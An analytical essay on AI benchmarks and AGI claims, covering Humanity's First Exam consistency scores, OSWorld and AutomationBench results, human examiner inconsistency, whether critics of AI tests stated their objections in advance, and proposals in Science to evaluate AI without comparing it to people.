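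Every family began with a question that people find easy but at least one of five leading or smaller models had answered wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd in an otherwise capable model.

The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. The stricter score counts a family of four question variants only if the model answers every variant correctly on each of four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers. On this score the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, and one weaker model got 18.6%.

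The fall from about 97% to 86% is smaller than chance alone would produce. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97 to the 16th power). So the best models must be getting most families right every time and repeatedly making mistakes on a few, mostly ones that involve pictures. Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists the most common kinds as misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. Longer reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text.

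This is a real weakness, but it is narrower than the claim that AI can't be trusted with easy questions. The exam also can't measure how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues picked ones that some model had already failed. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) reports that models improved significantly on the exam within six months. Google is now offering $50,000 in prizes to members of the public who find everyday questions that models still get wrong. New questions will keep the exam useful, but offering prizes for them comes close to rewarding the AI effect, in which people raise the standard for intelligence whenever machines meet it.

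### From tasks to jobs

Employers care less about whether a model can count mugs than whether it gets the work done. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the computer-use test, but it probably finishes a smaller share of the tasks, because OpenAI reported a partial score, which gives credit for unfinished tasks, on a subset that works without internet access. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5, which got 70.2%.

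Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test made by Zapier, whose software connects business programs. Zapier's chief executive, Wade Foster, wrote that no model had passed 40% before. According to eChai Ventures' repost of his announcement, Foster gave GPT-5.6 Sol's score as 28.8%, but OpenAI's own table lists it as 18.1%. Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore about 13 or 23 points, depending on which figure is used.

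No firm would process its invoices with software that failed more than half the time. But the score doesn't mean that Astra fails at 59% of ordinary office work, because Zapier had good reason to choose tasks hard enough to distinguish between good models.

A whole job also requires deciding what to do next, noticing mistakes and acting on criticism. Small error rates add up over many steps. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time and never catches its mistakes would fail at a 23-step job more often than not. OpenAI's GDPval, which Riemer and Peter mention, gets closer to real jobs by using actual work products such as project documents and data analyses, but a good data analysis is only one part of an analyst's job.

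Tests that resemble a whole job are much rarer. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, describes one in which AI agents worked as independent researchers for six days, each with a budget of $3,000. The agents were fairly competent at reviewing the literature, writing code, running experiments and producing papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' feedback, and their papers received verdicts of "reject" and "strong reject."

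Reviewers reject many papers written by people, so their verdicts alone are weak evidence. The agents' attachment to weak hypotheses is stronger evidence, because an adviser would soon stop a doctoral student who did the same. Those agents were older than Astra, and a newer model might choose better. The trial still shows how a system can do each part of a job well but do the whole job badly.

### People are uneven too

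The *Scientific American* essay suggests that human intelligence seems even only because people made themselves the standard. Evolution gave them adaptable reasoning and "a hard skull that limits the size of our databases."

They are inconsistent as well. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects the evidence on examiners. In 1912 and 1913, teachers grading identical exam papers gave marks that differed by dozens of points. In a clinical exam for British doctors, having a strict or a lenient examiner changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. Among 28 people grading computing students' work with the same rubric, agreement was close to zero, and graders didn't agree with their own earlier marks when they regraded the same work.

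*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that people's answers to reworded questions about values agreed about 85% of the time, while the answers of eight of the nine models tested agreed 100% of the time.

Humanity's First Exam would be hard for people too under its strict score, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. Someone who slipped at random on one easy question in 100 would manage this only 85% of the time, about the same as the five best models. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that most people can do, which is a much lower standard than doing them 16 times without a mistake.

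So inconsistency alone can't disqualify a machine. It matters more whether anyone can catch the mistakes. A tired bookkeeper's mistakes are scattered, and a second look finds most of them. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked several models 226 questions about satellite images, three times each. Astra was right all three times on 174 questions, wrong all three times on 34, and inconsistent on only 18. A majority vote of its three attempts would be right 81% of the time, the same as its average on a single attempt, so asking again wouldn't help.

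Asking a different model may not help much either. In *CogGym*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to fail on the same experiments. An employer can handle scattered errors with ordinary checking, but has to find out in advance where errors recur, and an exam designed for people won't necessarily cover those areas.

### Was the objection on record first?

A fair way to tell the AI effect from legitimate criticism is to check whether the critic stated the objection before AI passed the test and said what would satisfy them instead. A critic who did both can't have invented the objection to avoid admitting defeat.

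Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* stated that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or AGI while leading models were still doing poorly, so it did not raise the standard in response to high scores. By the fall of 2026, AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics while Astra still missed more than 40% of the exam, so a high score wasn't necessary for mathematical research either.

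In the mid-2010s, about a decade before GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, Gary Marcus was already working with colleagues on replacements for it. Nautilus' *Goodbye Turing Test, Bring on the Turing Decathlon* describes one in which a robot reads furniture instructions and holds each piece in place while a human teammate turns the screw. Scientific American mentions another, which would give machines the same standardized science tests as schoolchildren.

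AI has since passed school science tests, and Marcus did not declare that AGI had arrived. He had not raised his standard, because he had already suggested combining the tests into a "Turing Decathlon," in which passing one would not be enough. His bet with Brundage also meets both conditions. So he did not invent his objections afterwards, but that doesn't make him right. He was wrong, for example, to dismiss Schmidt's forecast about mathematics.

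Before any model had scored 1% on ARC-AGI-3, François Chollet said that rapid improvement on the test would represent real progress toward AGI, Semafor reported. When the improvement came, he accepted it as progress and moved his forecast earlier. ARC Prize had already written that new tests would be needed to measure the gap between AI and AGI.

The people who announce AGI should face the same check. The AGI Society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang tied his announcement to a definition, although OpenAI had set one in its 2018 charter. Marcus and Chollet did better on this point than either executive.

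An objection to a test can be valid even if critics raise it only after a machine has passed. Eugene Goostman won its contest in 2014 by posing as a 13-year-old boy with imperfect English, which showed how much a program can rely on excuses and jokes in a five-minute chat. It was reasonable to ask for longer conversations afterwards. But critics who object late have to explain what the result revealed about the test, besides that a machine could pass it.

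### Dropping the comparison with people

In "The next Turing tests," published in *Science* in August 2026, seven researchers proposed dropping the question of whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human. They argue that the Turing test's focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes the debate about AGI, although researchers largely abandoned the test itself years ago. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), by the Cambridge research center CHIA, summarizes the article.

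The lead author, José Hernández-Orallo of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, recalls arguing in 2000 that intelligence tests should be "non-Boolean, factorial, non-anthropomorphic, computational and meaningful" (Hernández-Orallo, 2020). The first three terms mean that tests should give more than a pass or fail, separate different abilities and not take humans as the model. His criteria were therefore not a reaction to machines starting to win.

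The *Science* article recommends evaluating AI from three standpoints, which it calls diversity, partnership and systemicity. In the accounts department they would lead to questions like these:

- **Diversity:** Does the model have the right strengths for this role, including remembering which client pays late? Whether it equals an accountant overall doesn't matter.
- **Partnership:** Do the accountants who work with it get better at their jobs, or do they forget how to check a ledger?
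- **Systemicity:** Is society better off if many firms do this? Europa Press' *El futuro de la IA* adds that the researchers want to simulate such effects in test environments before a system's release.

These are better questions than "Is it AGI?" for a firm deciding what to buy or a government deciding what to allow, but they are much harder to answer. Running a benchmark can take an afternoon, while the loss of a skill across a profession might take ten years to notice, and a simulation is only as reliable as its assumptions about people.

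Tests that don't compare machines with people do not settle whether AGI has arrived, because nearly every definition of AGI refers to human ability. An employer who is thinking of replacing a person with a machine also has to compare the two. *SuperARC* tries to measure general intelligence without this comparison, using a test built on the mathematics of compression and prediction, much like Legg and Hutter's formula. But such a scale has no point marked "human," so someone would have to test people on it before it could resolve a bet about human-level AI.
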